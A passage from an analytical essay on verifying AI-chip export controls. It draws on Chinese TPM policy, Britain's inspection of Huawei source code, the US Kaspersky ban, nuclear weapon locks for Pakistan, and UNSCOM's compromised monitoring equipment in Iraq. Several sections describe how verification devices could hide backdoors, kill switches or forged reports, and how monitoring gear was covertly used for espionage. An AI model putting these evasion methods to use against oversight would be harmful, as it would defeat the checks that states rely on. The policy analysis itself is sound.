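This does not prove that China feared a hidden function or a copied key. Chinese researchers and market analysts had argued during the dispute that foreign TPMs threatened national industry, and OSCCA's ruling gave Sinosun new customers. Laskai and Segal (2021), in *The Encryption Debate in China*, describe Chinese encryption policy as a product of two competing interests, political control and commercial development. Both interests favoured a Chinese manufacturer. But Jetway's lack of customers suggests that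 Chinese computer makers wanted a chip from a Chinese supplier that would still work with Intel's processors and Microsoft's software, rather than a completely separate technology.

### From office computers to AI chips

An AI verification device could easily use replaceable cryptography too. It could sign every report twice, once with China's SM2 and once with an algorithm the United States trusts. A forger would have to break both, and neither state would need to rely on the other's algorithm.

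Domestic manufacture would be much harder to carry over to export controls. When a Chinese ministry uses a Chinese TPM to check its own computers, it only has to trust a Chinese manufacturer. If the same manufacturer made the device that reported on Chinese AI chips to the United States, it could keep a copy of the endorsement key and use it to sign false reports. The United States would therefore have little reason to believe the device's reports. China's draft counterterrorism law, which American officials criticised in 2015, would add to their suspicion because it appeared to require backdoors and the reporting of encryption keys. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that Western countries had similar laws (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2019).

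Aarne and Petrie's idea of using one security processor from each bloc would help with the keys. But if both processors received their measurements from Nvidia's firmware, China would still depend on an American company to measure honestly.

The larger difference is who receives the report. A TPM has no network connection of its own, so software on the computer passes on its reports. The owner can usually choose who gets them, though an employer or a film company may require a report. Under an export-control scheme, the recipient would be an American company or the US government, which could use the report to cut off the owner's supply of chips. A location report would be just as useful for that purpose if a Chinese-made module signed it with SM2.

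## Source-code inspection of Huawei and Kaspersky

China dealt with its doubts about foreign TPMs by licensing Chinese companies to make them. Britain could not easily do the same for its telephone and broadband networks, because it no longer had a large manufacturer of its own and had only a few foreign ones to choose from. It let operators buy from Huawei and had inspectors examine the company's source code. Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, later invited foreign governments to read its code too. Britain nevertheless decided in 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks, and the United States banned Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024. Reading the code could not have resolved the main official concern in either case.

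### An inspection centre inside Huawei

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned and funded the centre and employed its staff, but GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, chose its leaders and decided what it examined. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) later took over that role. All permanent staff needed the security clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers. Three recruits failed the vetting in 2017 and had to leave.

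By the end of 2018 the centre had 38 staff. They could read Huawei's source code, request hardware from its headquarters and test products on copies of British operators' networks. They evaluated 39 products that year, and the NCSC wanted them to examine every relevant product at least once every two years.

Inspectors paid by the company they inspect may go easy on it, so the government added an oversight board in 2014. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* describes how the board worked. The head of the NCSC chaired it, and a senior Huawei executive was his deputy. Other members came from Huawei, government departments, BT and Vodafone. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say if members disagreed. Each year the accountants Ernst & Young checked whether Huawei's headquarters could interfere with the centre, and never found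 a serious weakness. The board agreed its reports unanimously, so the Huawei executives on it accepted the criticisms in them.

The buyer's intelligence agency was in charge, so this was not neutral certification. That suited Britain, but it meant a foreign intelligence agency could for a time know more about a weakness in Huawei's equipment than Huawei did. The centre normally reported a flaw to the NCSC, the operators and Huawei at the same time. If the flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, the centre could withhold the details from Huawei while Britain protected itself, as it did in 2019. A state that let a rival inspect its AI hardware would have to accept the same risk.

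### How build matching works

A computer cannot run source code directly. A program called a compiler first translates it into a binary, a file of instructions for the processor. Inspectors read the source code, but the network runs the binary. Build matching, which the board calls binary equivalence, connects the two:

1. The supplier hands over the complete source code, with the exact versions and settings of the compiler and other tools.
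2. The inspectors examine the source code.
3. They compile it themselves on a clean computer.
4. They compare their binary with the one the supplier has released to customers. If the hashes of the two files match, the files are identical.
5. If the hashes differ, the inspectors look for the cause. Some differences are harmless, such as a compiler recording the time at which it ran.
6. They check that the operator has installed the same release.

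The binary compiled from the inspected source code does not have to be identical to the one in use, provided the inspectors can explain every difference. A match shows that the product runs the inspected code, but not that the code is secure.

Comparing the supplier's binary with one that inspectors build from the source code also requires a trustworthy compiler. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a compiler could insert a backdoor into a program whose source code was clean. If inspectors used the supplier's corrupted compiler, both binaries would contain the backdoor and would match. Inspectors therefore have to examine the compiler too, or get one from a source they trust.

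A well-run software company can match builds of its source code to the software it ships almost automatically, but Huawei took most of a decade to do this. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) traces the delay to 2011, when the centre first tried to match Huawei's builds. Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for features British operators had bought, and the centre could not rebuild a whole product from it. The centre did not receive complete code until 2017.

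The inspectors then found that Huawei could not reliably reproduce its own products. Its build computers held leftovers from earlier work, and some of its compilers could produce different results from the same code. Components with the same version number sometimes had significantly different contents.

| Year | State of build matching |
|---|---|
| 2011 | First attempt fails because the code is incomplete |
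| 2017 | One product matched, a piece of broadband equipment |
| 2018 | No operator can install the matched version; checks on other products remain unfinished |
| 2019 | Eight builds matched |
| 2020 | Eight builds meet the requirement; Huawei promises matching for all network products sold in Britain from December |

For most of the centre's first nine years, its staff could not be sure that they were reading the code that ran in British networks. The NCSC doubted that the successes of 2019 would last, because Huawei was matching builds as a special project for Britain rather than as part of its normal process. Huawei also supplied many versions of the same product, and in 2019 the centre had to analyse five versions of one 5G base station for four operators. These difficulties arose with software, which is much easier to match than a chip.

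### Defects without proof of a backdoor

In July 2018 the board lowered its assessment and said it could give "only limited assurance" that Britain had dealt with the risks from Huawei. One reason was the failure to match builds. The other was that many products relied on another company's operating system, whose normal support would end in 2020, although Huawei expected customers to use the products for longer.

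The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* was harsher. It found "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering. One example concerned OpenSSL, a free library that many programs use to encrypt connections. Programmers need to keep it up to date because attackers can look up the flaws in old versions. The software for one of Huawei's 4G base stations contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, in four versions, and 304 partial copies. A later release had only six complete copies, but it still seemed to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

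Another example was Huawei's use of unsafe functions to copy data in memory. Data that is too long for its destination can overwrite whatever comes next, and an attacker may be able to use this to take over the machine. Huawei's own rules required safe functions, which check the length first. But on a circuit board that handled untrusted connections, about 11% of the direct calls to copying functions were to unsafe ones. The inspectors also found source code that gave an unsafe function a name beginning with "SAFE", so anyone reading the rest of the program would have thought the length was checked. The oversight board suspected that some developers were hiding bad code instead of fixing it.

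A saboteur might use the same trick, but the NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects. The number of defects supports that view, since a saboteur needs only a few and has reason not to attract attention with hundreds. But it also makes sabotage harder to rule out, because a planted flaw can look exactly like a mistake and would be hard to spot among several hundred mistakes. The NCSC warned that a range of attackers could exploit the defects, whoever had caused them.

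Huawei interpreted the findings more favourably. Its chairman, Guo Ping, said in a response published by Huawei (2019) that the report confirmed there were no backdoors in the company's technology. The board had not confirmed this, and could not have while its inspectors were unable to match the code to the installed software. However, eight years of unusually close inspection had produced no public evidence of a backdoor. Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* also argued that finding so many problems showed the inspection system was working, and the board agreed. The company promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its engineering, though the NCSC had seen no credible plan for the money.

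Guo also challenged other manufacturers to open their code. The South China Morning Post reports his claim that Huawei was the only major supplier of telecoms equipment to allow such tests. He had a point, because without a similar public report on Ericsson or Nokia, outsiders could learn only that Huawei's code fell short of what the NCSC expected, not whether it was worse than its competitors' code.

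Inspection did make British networks safer. In 2018 alone, the centre told operators about several hundred flaws and other problems, which they could fix or guard against. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) records that Huawei dealt effectively with every flaw the centre reported in 2020. By the end of that year, only a quarter of the circuit boards with the outdated operating system still needed attention.

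However, the inspectors could not assume that the next version would be better. In 2019 they found critical flaws in broadband equipment, and operators had to take what the board called "extraordinary action" to protect their networks. Huawei fixed the flaws, but the fix added a command that could switch off other security checks. The 2021 report still found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's engineering.

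### The American rule that changed Britain's decision

In January 2020, knowing all this, the British government decided to keep Huawei in the country's 5G networks, but restricted it to the less sensitive parts and limited its share of those parts. The NCSC believed that operators could manage the remaining risk if they designed their networks carefully and the inspections continued. The government reversed the decision six months later, but not because of any new finding about Huawei's code.

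In May 2019, the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign companies. This did limited damage at first, because products made abroad were mostly exempt if American content made up no more than 25% of them. Huawei had also stockpiled parts, and it replaced many American chips with its own designs.

A new US rule in May 2020 closed that route. *Commerce Ramps Up Huawei Export Restrictions*, a client note from the law firm Wiley, explains how the rule applied to factories outside the United States. For example, a factory in Taiwan needed a US licence to deliver a Huawei-designed processor to Huawei, even one with no American parts, if essential machines in the factory were American or relied on certain American technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory used such machines.

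The NCSC considered how Huawei might respond to the rule. Huawei could ignore it, but had said it would not. It could rebuild its products around other companies' processors, but that would be a major engineering task, and Washington could easily tighten the rule again. It could try to make chips without American technology, which the NCSC thought would normally take decades. The United States could also relent, but that seemed unlikely.

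If Huawei redesigned its products, much of what the inspectors had learned over ten years would no longer apply. They would also have to examine the new tools Huawei used to design and make its chips, for much the same reason they had to worry about compilers. The centre had about 40 staff and could not recruit enough specialists for this work. The NCSC concluded that gaining confidence in the redesigned equipment would be extremely hard and perhaps impossible.

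The US rule was meant to deny Huawei chips, but it also obstructed Britain's inspections of Huawei's equipment. The centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which was on the Entity List, so Huawei could apparently no longer send it the affected products, designs or binaries. The NCSC and Huawei resolved this in November 2020 by moving the centre to a new company that was not on the list. The United States and China would have to deal with similar obstacles before they could inspect each other's AI hardware, since US export controls cover much of the technology involved.

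On 14 July 2020 the UK government told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of the year and to finish removing it from their networks by the end of 2027. The NCSC's analysis supports the first instruction better than the second. The NCSC advised against using redesigned 5G equipment, but warned that replacing all of Huawei's existing equipment quickly would be more dangerous than keeping it. The seven-year deadline avoided most of that danger, but the NCSC gave no security reason for removing older 5G equipment that the centre could go on inspecting.

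Politics probably explains part of the difference. The Trump administration had been pressing its allies to exclude Huawei, and some MPs in Britain's governing Conservative Party had rebelled over the January decision. The new American rule gave ministers a real technical reason to change course at a convenient time. The oversight board had no input into the decision.

Fibre broadband shows how much Britain's decisions depended on the alternatives to Huawei. The NCSC would normally have advised against new Huawei equipment there too, but Nokia was the only other established supplier. Relying on one company seemed more dangerous than using Huawei equipment that the inspectors might not be able to vouch for, so the NCSC allowed operators to keep buying it for a short time. Huawei was subject to the same Chinese laws whether it sold fibre or 5G equipment, but Britain could replace it more easily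 in 5G.

Parliament gave the government stronger powers over telecoms suppliers in 2021, and ministers used them in October 2022 to make the removal dates legally binding. As of December 2026, operators have about a year left to take Huawei's equipment out of their 5G networks.

### Kaspersky opens its code

Kaspersky began its Global Transparency Initiative in October 2017, a month after the US government ordered federal agencies to remove the company's software. American newspapers were reporting that Russian spies had used Kaspersky's software to find secret NSA files on a contractor's home computer. Kaspersky denied helping them but confirmed that its software had copied a file containing secret NSA material to its servers because the file looked like malware. It said it had deleted the material.

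Even by Kaspersky's account, its software had worked as intended. Antivirus software has to scan a computer's files, and many products send suspicious ones to the manufacturer for analysis. An intelligence agency could object to that without believing the software contained a backdoor.

Under the initiative, Kaspersky opened its first review centre in Zurich in 2018 and added others in Europe, Asia and Latin America. Governments and business customers could visit to inspect the source code, updates and malware-detection rules. They could also compile the code and compare the result with the published program, a check Huawei was still struggling with. But these were visits to the supplier's premises, and no foreign government had a permanent team there like the one in Banbury.

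Kaspersky also moved the storage and processing of much of its customers' data from Russia to Switzerland and hired outside auditors. In 2019 one of the four largest accounting firms examined how the company protected its antivirus updates from unauthorised changes, and in 2020 the certification company TÜV Austria approved its system for managing data security. The auditors could confirm that Kaspersky followed sound procedures, including some that protected against a dishonest employee, but not what would happen if the Russian government ordered the company to change those procedures.

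### The American prohibition

The US Department of Justice asked the Commerce Department to investigate Kaspersky in August 2021. Commerce demanded documents in 2022, met the company and sent it a provisional decision in October 2023. Kaspersky replied in January 2024 with objections and proposed safeguards. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which also controls exports of AI chips to China, announced its ban on 20 June in *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024).

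The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) starts from Russia's legal power over Kaspersky. Kaspersky developed much of its software in Russia, a Russian company held the rights to the software, and the founder and majority owner, Eugene Kaspersky, lived there. Russian law requires companies to help the FSB, the country's main security service. Kaspersky did not dispute that this requirement applied to it.

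BIS then considered what Russia could do with that power. Antivirus software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which gives it access to everything on the computer. Kaspersky could therefore copy sensitive files or install malware through an update. It could also do harm without malicious code, by withholding protection against a particular virus from chosen customers or by telling Russian hackers which computers ran software with a flaw that nobody else knew about.

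Kaspersky proposed changes to its American operations and staffing, along with technical safeguards. According to TweakTown's *Kaspersky hits back at US government over the banning of its products*, the company also offered to let an independent reviewer check its products, database updates and detection rules. This was a serious offer because it covered the updates as well as the program.

| Kaspersky's safeguard or argument | BIS's objection |
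|---|---|
| Change its American operations and staff | Employees in Russia could still reach the systems |
| Staff in Russia see only data that does not identify individuals | Managers can change internal policies, and the software collects data that could identify people |
| Existing protections keep malicious code out of updates | Kaspersky could help hackers without sending malicious code |
| Further technical and operational measures | They would not stop Kaspersky from withholding updates or misusing its access to the kernel |

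BIS answered the proposals in detail in a confidential appendix, so outsiders cannot judge how fairly it treated each one. But reviewing updates would clearly be difficult. Antivirus companies send them out many times a day because new malware spreads quickly, and checking each one before release would leave customers unprotected for longer. If a reviewer checked updates only after release, the risk of exposure might deter Kaspersky from sending a malicious one, but the review could not prevent the damage if it did. The reviewer would notice a withheld update only if they knew about the threat that Kaspersky had discovered and kept to itself.

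Kaspersky (2024) replied that the decision rested on the "geopolitical climate and theoretical concerns" and not on a full evaluation of its products. The public determination does describe what Russia could do, and gives no example of Kaspersky's software harming an American customer. BIS considered it irrelevant how well the software caught viruses if Russia could use it against the United States, and did not claim that it worked badly. BIS also objected that none of the technical and operational measures for protecting data was "completely effective", a standard that hardly any inspection scheme could meet.

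The agency still had a reasonable case. If it had waited for proof that Russia had used the software for an attack, the attack would already have happened. American customers could also easily switch to another antivirus program, so the ban cost them much less than removing Huawei cost Britain.

From 20 July 2024, Kaspersky could not sell the banned products to new American customers, and from 29 September it could not send updates to existing ones. It closed its American business and transferred its antivirus customers to another company. Many of them found that an update had replaced Kaspersky's program with the other company's product, UltraAV. Some complained that they had received no warning, although Kaspersky had announced the transfer. The replacement was not malicious, but it showed how much control an antivirus supplier has over what runs on a customer's computer.

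The determination has no expiry date. Australia banned Kaspersky's products from its government systems in February 2025, again citing the risk of foreign interference.

### Jurisdiction as a control objection

BIS objected mainly to who could give Kaspersky orders, and publishing more code would not have changed that. The agency hinted at a different remedy when it complained that Kaspersky's plan did not separate the company's American operations from its foreign ones. An independent American company with its own engineers, servers and updates might have met the objection, but Kaspersky would then have lost control of its American business.

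Under the ban, Kaspersky could still sell Americans training, reports on cyber threats and some kinds of advice, as long as these were purely informational or educational. BIS objected to a Russian company having continuous access to American computers. If it had refused on principle to accept anything from a Russian company, it would have banned these too.

Britain had known since 2010 that Huawei was subject to Chinese law, but it used the company's equipment anyway. It could do so because network operators could keep Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of their networks and buy from more than one supplier, which limited the damage a hostile order from Beijing could do. An antivirus program is much harder to contain because it needs access to the whole computer to work. This favours verification devices that give the foreign supplier little access and that the host state can cut off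 from outside instructions.

China could make nearly the same argument about Nvidia that BIS made about Kaspersky, because Nvidia is subject to American law and signs its chips' firmware. By BIS's reasoning, publishing the code for Nvidia's monitoring agent would not be enough to resolve China's concerns.

American officials could reply that an American company can challenge a government order in an independent court, as Apple did in 2016 when the FBI wanted help unlocking an iPhone, whereas a Russian company has little hope of defying the FSB. That difference is important for Nvidia and its American customers, but it would reassure Beijing much less, because Nvidia would have little chance of persuading an American court to overrule an export restriction on China.

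## American nuclear weapon locks and Pakistan

After the attacks of September 2001, officials in Washington feared that terrorists might steal Pakistan's nuclear weapons. They debated giving Pakistan the American version of the permissive action link (PAL), a lock that prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without an authorised code. They decided against it, and Pakistan says it has since built its own locks.

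### Who holds the code

The lock is essentially a switch in the weapon's firing circuit. As Sanger and Broad explained in *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007), a New York Times investigation, the user must enter a numeric code to start the timer for arming and detonation. Most of these switches disable themselves after a fixed number of wrong codes, and some also set off a small explosion that ruins the warhead. This limit lets a short code protect the weapon well. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so a thief with ten guesses would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it. Designers bury the lock deep inside the weapon to make it hard to bypass.

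The United States first used these locks, called permissive action links (PALs), to keep control of weapons based in other countries. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for all American nuclear weapons in Europe, partly because Washington worried that a host country's forces might seize them. Ukraine was later in a similar position to those host countries. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Ukraine was left with the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile but could not use the weapons because Russia controlled the codes and the command system. Ukraine agreed to give them up in 1994.

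A PAL therefore protects a government against thieves and its own rogue officers if that government holds the codes, but if another state holds them, the government cannot use its weapons without that state's permission.

### Why help a rival lock its weapons

A state might want even its rivals to lock their nuclear weapons, because a rogue officer or a terrorist could use an unlocked one against it. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told Sanger and Broad that the United States should help any country that acquired nuclear weapons, including China and Iran, to lock them.

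The Clinton administration decided in the early 1990s not to share the locks with China. Its experts feared that the technology would improve Chinese warheads and reveal how American ones worked. Locks can also make weapons easier to use, because a government that trusts its locks may send weapons out to more military units, as the United States did in Europe.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites American cooperation with the Soviet Union on permissive action links (PALs), the locks on nuclear weapons, as a case of one country making a rival safer for its own benefit. But according to officials interviewed by Sanger and Broad, the United States shared ideas about its safeguards with other countries during the Cold War, not the technology.

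The United States used a method called "negative guidance" with France. In secret talks that began in the early 1970s, French scientists described their approaches to warhead design, and the Americans told them whether they were on the right track. This got around legal limits on sharing weapons technology, but it could reveal a lot. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of remaining possibilities, so 20 answers are in principle enough to pick out one design from about a million.

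### The debate after September 2001

Most of what is publicly known about the American debate over Pakistan comes from current and former officials whom Sanger and Broad did not name. Their newspaper had known about the aid programme for more than three years but delayed the story because the Bush administration argued that publishing it could harm the work. The administration's objection is good evidence that the programme existed, though not that every detail in the story is right.

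The United States first considered sharing security techniques with Pakistan after Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests, when the Clinton administration still hoped to persuade it to give up its weapons. The question returned in 2001, as Secretary of State Colin Powell prepared to visit Islamabad and American forces prepared to invade Afghanistan. Some officials feared that the Taliban would look for Pakistan's weapons. Many government nuclear experts wanted to offer Pakistan permissive action links (PALs), but other officials worried about teaching it too much about American weapons.

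The lawyers settled the matter by concluding that helping Pakistan's weapons programme, even with protective equipment, would violate both American law and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty recognises only countries that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, and Pakistan had tested later and never joined the treaty. The lawyers also objected that the technology was classified, which Agnew called "nonsense".

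The Bush administration instead spent almost $100 million over six years on training and equipment that did not involve the inside of a warhead. It trained Pakistani staff in the United States and paid for a training centre in Pakistan, which was behind schedule in 2007. It supplied helicopters, night-vision goggles, fences, surveillance systems and equipment for detecting nuclear material.

Pakistan's Foreign Office called the newspaper's account exaggerated but confirmed that the two countries were cooperating. According to Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007), the Foreign Office described "rudimentary training" and basic equipment to stop smuggling at ports and other exit points. Both accounts include training and detection equipment, and they differ mainly on the extent of the help.

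Feroz Hassan Khan gives a more detailed Pakistani account in *Nuclear Security in Pakistan*. Khan is a retired brigadier who worked in the Strategic Plans Division, the military body that manages the arsenal. He writes that the division examined Powell's offer of assistance, accepted the training and declined transfers of technology, which it considered intrusive or a threat to secrecy. His source is a briefing by the division, so this is the official Pakistani version, but he wrote under his own name, while most of the American officials were anonymous.

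Neither account describes Pakistan turning down a formal American offer of PALs. The American lawyers may have ruled out the locks before Pakistan had to decide. *No PALs For Paks* (2007), a post on the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk, took the New York Times investigation as definitive evidence that Washington had not shared the locks, and Khan also writes that Pakistan accepted none. Both contradict a 2004 claim in Britain's Daily Telegraph that the United States had supplied a code system for Pakistan's missiles.

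### Kill switches and secrecy

Sanger and Broad report, without giving a source, that the Pakistanis suspected any American technology in their warheads might contain a secret kill switch. Sanger (2009) goes further in *Nuclear-armed Jihadis*, writing that Pakistan would have assumed an American lock could let someone in the Pentagon track or disable its weapons, and that it would "undoubtedly" have been right. He offers no evidence that Pakistan would have been right, and neither article names a Pakistani official who expressed the fear.

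Pakistan's fear was still technically reasonable, perhaps more so than the Chinese regulator's suspicion of a kill switch in Nvidia's H20. Some American locks are designed to ruin the warhead after too many wrong codes. A saboteur would only need to add a hidden way to trigger the explosive already in the weapon.

Khan gives a different reason for refusing. To fit a lock into Pakistan's weapons, the Americans would have needed details of the weapons' design, and he writes that no country shares such secrets. This is a form of the use objection, because the harm would come from correctly installing a device that does only what its supplier says. Even if the United States had published the lock's complete design and proved that it had no hidden function, Pakistan would still have had to describe its warheads to the people installing the lock.

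The help Pakistan accepted suggests that it cared about keeping its arsenal secret at least as much as about avoiding kill switches. Khan thought Pakistan was unlikely to allow foreign radiation sensors at any sensitive site, but willing to use them at places such as major bridges. Such sensors cannot disable a warhead, but they could help a foreign government find one. Sanger and Broad also report deep suspicion in Pakistan's military that the aid programme was really meant to find out how to locate the arsenal and, if necessary, disable it.

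Pakistan accepted some American equipment, but it became more cautious the closer the equipment came to its weapons. It was often reluctant to show how or where it used the equipment it accepted. One unnamed former official complained that "you are never sure what you really accomplished".

### Pakistan's own codes

Lieutenant General Khalid Kidwai, who ran the Strategic Plans Division, told Sanger on the record that he had solved the problem by having Pakistani engineers develop their own locks. He said these locks, which Sanger nicknamed "Pak-PALs", were as safe as the American ones.

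Other Pakistani accounts support part of this. Durrani's *Pakistan’s Strategic Thinking and the Role of Nuclear Weapons* (2004) describes a system of codes at launch sites and a rule that two or three people must act together. Durrani, a retired Pakistani general, wrote the study for Sandia National Laboratories, the American institution that had developed PALs. He does not explain whether the codes lock the warhead itself, which would stop a thief, or only authenticate the order to launch it, which might not.

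Pakistan uses other safeguards besides codes. According to Khan, in peacetime it keeps its warheads apart from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them, so a thief who broke into one site might not find a complete weapon. It also screens the people who work on its nuclear weapons. Kidwai told Sanger that his staff monitored employees' bank accounts, foreign trips and contacts with possible extremists. Durrani writes that this screening includes many elements of the American programme for checking the reliability of nuclear staff.

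The United States may also have advised Pakistan on the locks. Sanger found nobody willing to discuss it and could only suggest the talks with France as a possible precedent.

### Sharing a principle

The principles behind a PAL are simple enough to explain in public. The weapon should not work without a code, the lock should limit guesses, and no one should be able to use the weapon alone. A country with the engineers to build a nuclear weapon can probably use these principles to build its own lock instead of importing one.

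Negative guidance shares more than the principle but less than the device. It gives the recipient some of the supplier's experience, but each side learns something about the other's designs.

| What the supplier shares | What the supplier reveals | What the recipient reveals | How the supplier could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finished lock | Its design, if the recipient takes it apart | Details of the weapon it must fit | Hide a function in the lock |
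| Negative guidance | A little with each answer | Its own design ideas | Approve an idea it knows how to defeat |
| A general principle | Very little | Nothing | Hardly at all |

Sharing only the principle behind the locks would have avoided most of the objections on both sides. Pakistan would not have had to describe its warheads or trust an American component, and the United States would not have had to reveal its designs. But Pakistan might have built a poor lock. American engineers had been improving theirs since the early 1960s, and a country starting from the general idea could easily repeat mistakes they had already corrected.

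Unlike China's makers of computer security chips, Pakistan did not need a common standard, because a nuclear lock only has to work with its owner's weapons.

RAND draws a similar lesson for AI. It suggests that the United States may want Chinese AI to be safer for America's own protection, but warns that technical help could also make that AI more capable. RAND therefore thinks cooperation on subjects such as risk management and incident reporting may be safer. China could apply what it learned with its own staff and systems, much as Pakistan did when it learned about screening nuclear workers.

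### A lock only its owner has to trust

Pakistan's solution worked because its government did not have to prove anything to Washington. The government itself wanted to stop terrorists or rebellious officers from using its weapons, so it had a good reason to build an effective lock. If it did, the United States became safer too, even though no American had inspected the lock.

Americans could not be sure that it had. Admiral Michael Mullen, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in 2008 that he believed the weapons were secure, but added that "there are limits to what I know". A letter published by the Arms Control Association was titled *"Trust Us" Is Not Enough in Pakistan*. The Pakistani journalist Ejaz Haider replied to Sanger that Pakistan did not need to tell the world how its locks worked, and he was right as far as a purely domestic safeguard is concerned.

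Even an owner that benefits from a lock may not use it properly. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear safety, said that the US Air Force kept the codes for all its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977 because it worried about not having the codes in an emergency. The Air Force denied that anyone had ever used such a code to enable a missile. If Blair was right, a foreign government that knew the missiles had locks would have greatly overestimated how well they were protected.

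A state under inspection may want the verification device to fail. A state secretly exceeding an agreed limit on computing would benefit from a meter that undercounted, so other states would doubt a meter it had built itself, just as Washington would doubt reports from a Chinese-made security chip.

Pakistan could keep the design of its locks secret from everyone. China, however, would have to let American experts examine its meter before they could believe the results, and it would want the same access to the American meter.

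## UN inspectors in Iraq and monitoring cameras in Iran

Unlike Pakistan's locks, a limit on AI computing would need an outside inspector. Rivals that distrust each other's inspectors could give the work to an international body. Iraq and Iran both had such a body's equipment on their territory, and both alleged that it served an enemy's intelligence services. Iraq's allegation was at least partly true. Iran offered no evidence, and it accepted new cameras after its officials had examined a sample. But six months later it removed many of the cameras in a political dispute.

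### Inspectors on loan

The UN Security Council created the Special Commission (UNSCOM) in April 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical weapons, biological weapons and long-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, handled Iraq's nuclear programme. Economic sanctions were to last until Iraq had disarmed. According to the Frontline television documentary *Spying on Saddam* (1999), no international arms agency had ever tried to disarm a country against its will.

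UNSCOM relied mainly on staff whom governments lent and continued to pay. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led it until 1997, defended this arrangement to Scoblic and Rice (*Shifting Priorities*, 2000). He said that the Security Council had wanted to avoid a permanent bureaucracy and that the borrowed staff had the same contractual duties as other UN field staff. Iraq financed the commission, at first from frozen assets and later from oil sales.

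The commission also borrowed a U-2 spy plane from the CIA to take aerial photographs. David Kay, who had led early nuclear inspections, called relying on intelligence agencies "a bargain with the devil". Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer who became one of the commission's chief inspectors, said the UN had nobody who could interpret such photographs, so governments had to lend analysts as well. He was dissatisfied with the CIA's analysis and, with Ekeus's permission, took the photographs to Israel. The Israelis might know who worked in a building or what cargo had gone in, and in return they saw American images.

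UNSCOM needed this help because Iraq was lying. Iraq hid the full extent of its biological weapons programme until 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected and described how the regime concealed its weapons. Amorim (1999) reported in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* that the inspectors had nonetheless destroyed or accounted for 817 of Iraq's 819 imported long-range missiles and supervised or certified the elimination of more than 88,000 chemical munitions. Because Iraq had so much to hide, it had good reason to call the inspectors spies, whether or not it believed they were.

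### Radio scanners and camera relays

American intelligence agencies listened to Iraqi communications through UNSCOM in two ways, one that the commission had asked for help with and another that it apparently knew nothing about.

The operation that the UN inspection commission knew about began in February 1996 and used radio scanners. Iraqi security services kept moving evidence before the inspectors arrived. To catch them doing it, the inspectors listened to the services' radios, mobile phones and walkie-talkies from their Baghdad headquarters, using equipment the United States had supplied. Lynch (1999) reports in *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* that British and Israeli analysts helped the inspectors understand what they heard.

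The same security services also protected Saddam Hussein, so anyone listening for hidden missiles would also hear about the president's bodyguards. Ritter said that if his team found anything about Hussein's personal safety, "we would dump it". Washington, however, kept such material. *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, in Arms Control Today, reports that American officials confirmed intercepting the services' coded radio traffic at UNSCOM's request. They gave the commission's leaders the parts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. The officials blamed Iraq for using the same people to guard its weapons and its leader.

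The other operation used UNSCOM's video cameras. Nextgov's *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections* (2000) describes 30 cameras at seven sites. They originally ran on batteries and recorded on tape, so someone had to drive to each site to change the batteries and collect the tapes. In 1996 the United States provided radio relays that sent the pictures to Baghdad.

On 2 March 1999 the Washington Post reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in this equipment to pick up microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their units. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, points out that the operation ran without UNSCOM's knowledge and collected information unrelated to its mandate. At least two other technicians whom the United States lent to run the cameras worked for the CIA, according to a summary of the newspaper's report in CBS News'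 *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

| | Radio scanners | Camera relays |
|---|---|---|
| What UNSCOM agreed to | Listening for signs of hidden weapons | Sending video to Baghdad |
| What the Americans also obtained | Information about the regime's security services | Military communications |
| Whether UNSCOM knew | It knew of the scanners, but its leaders and Ritter disagree about who controlled them in 1998 | Its leaders say they did not |
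| US government's response | Confirmed the interceptions | Refused to comment on the details |

The evidence about the relays is weaker because it comes from a newspaper that relied on unnamed officials and documents. A White House spokesman said that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM's search for weapons, but would not discuss whether Washington had left the commission uninformed.

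If the report was right, the people who installed and maintained the relays had added an extra antenna. A relay needs an antenna to work, so an inspector who saw one would have had no reason to be suspicious. To discover the extra antenna, someone would have had to open the equipment and ask what each part was for.

### Ritter, Butler and Ekeus

Ritter resigned in August 1998 and later accused the United States of taking over UNSCOM. He said that the inspectors had controlled the scanners until March 1998, when Washington pressed Britain and Israel to stop helping. The Americans took control in April, with the approval of Richard Butler, Ekeus's successor. By July they had largely automated the system and could listen remotely. According to Ritter, they had never briefed the UN operation on what they heard by the time he left.

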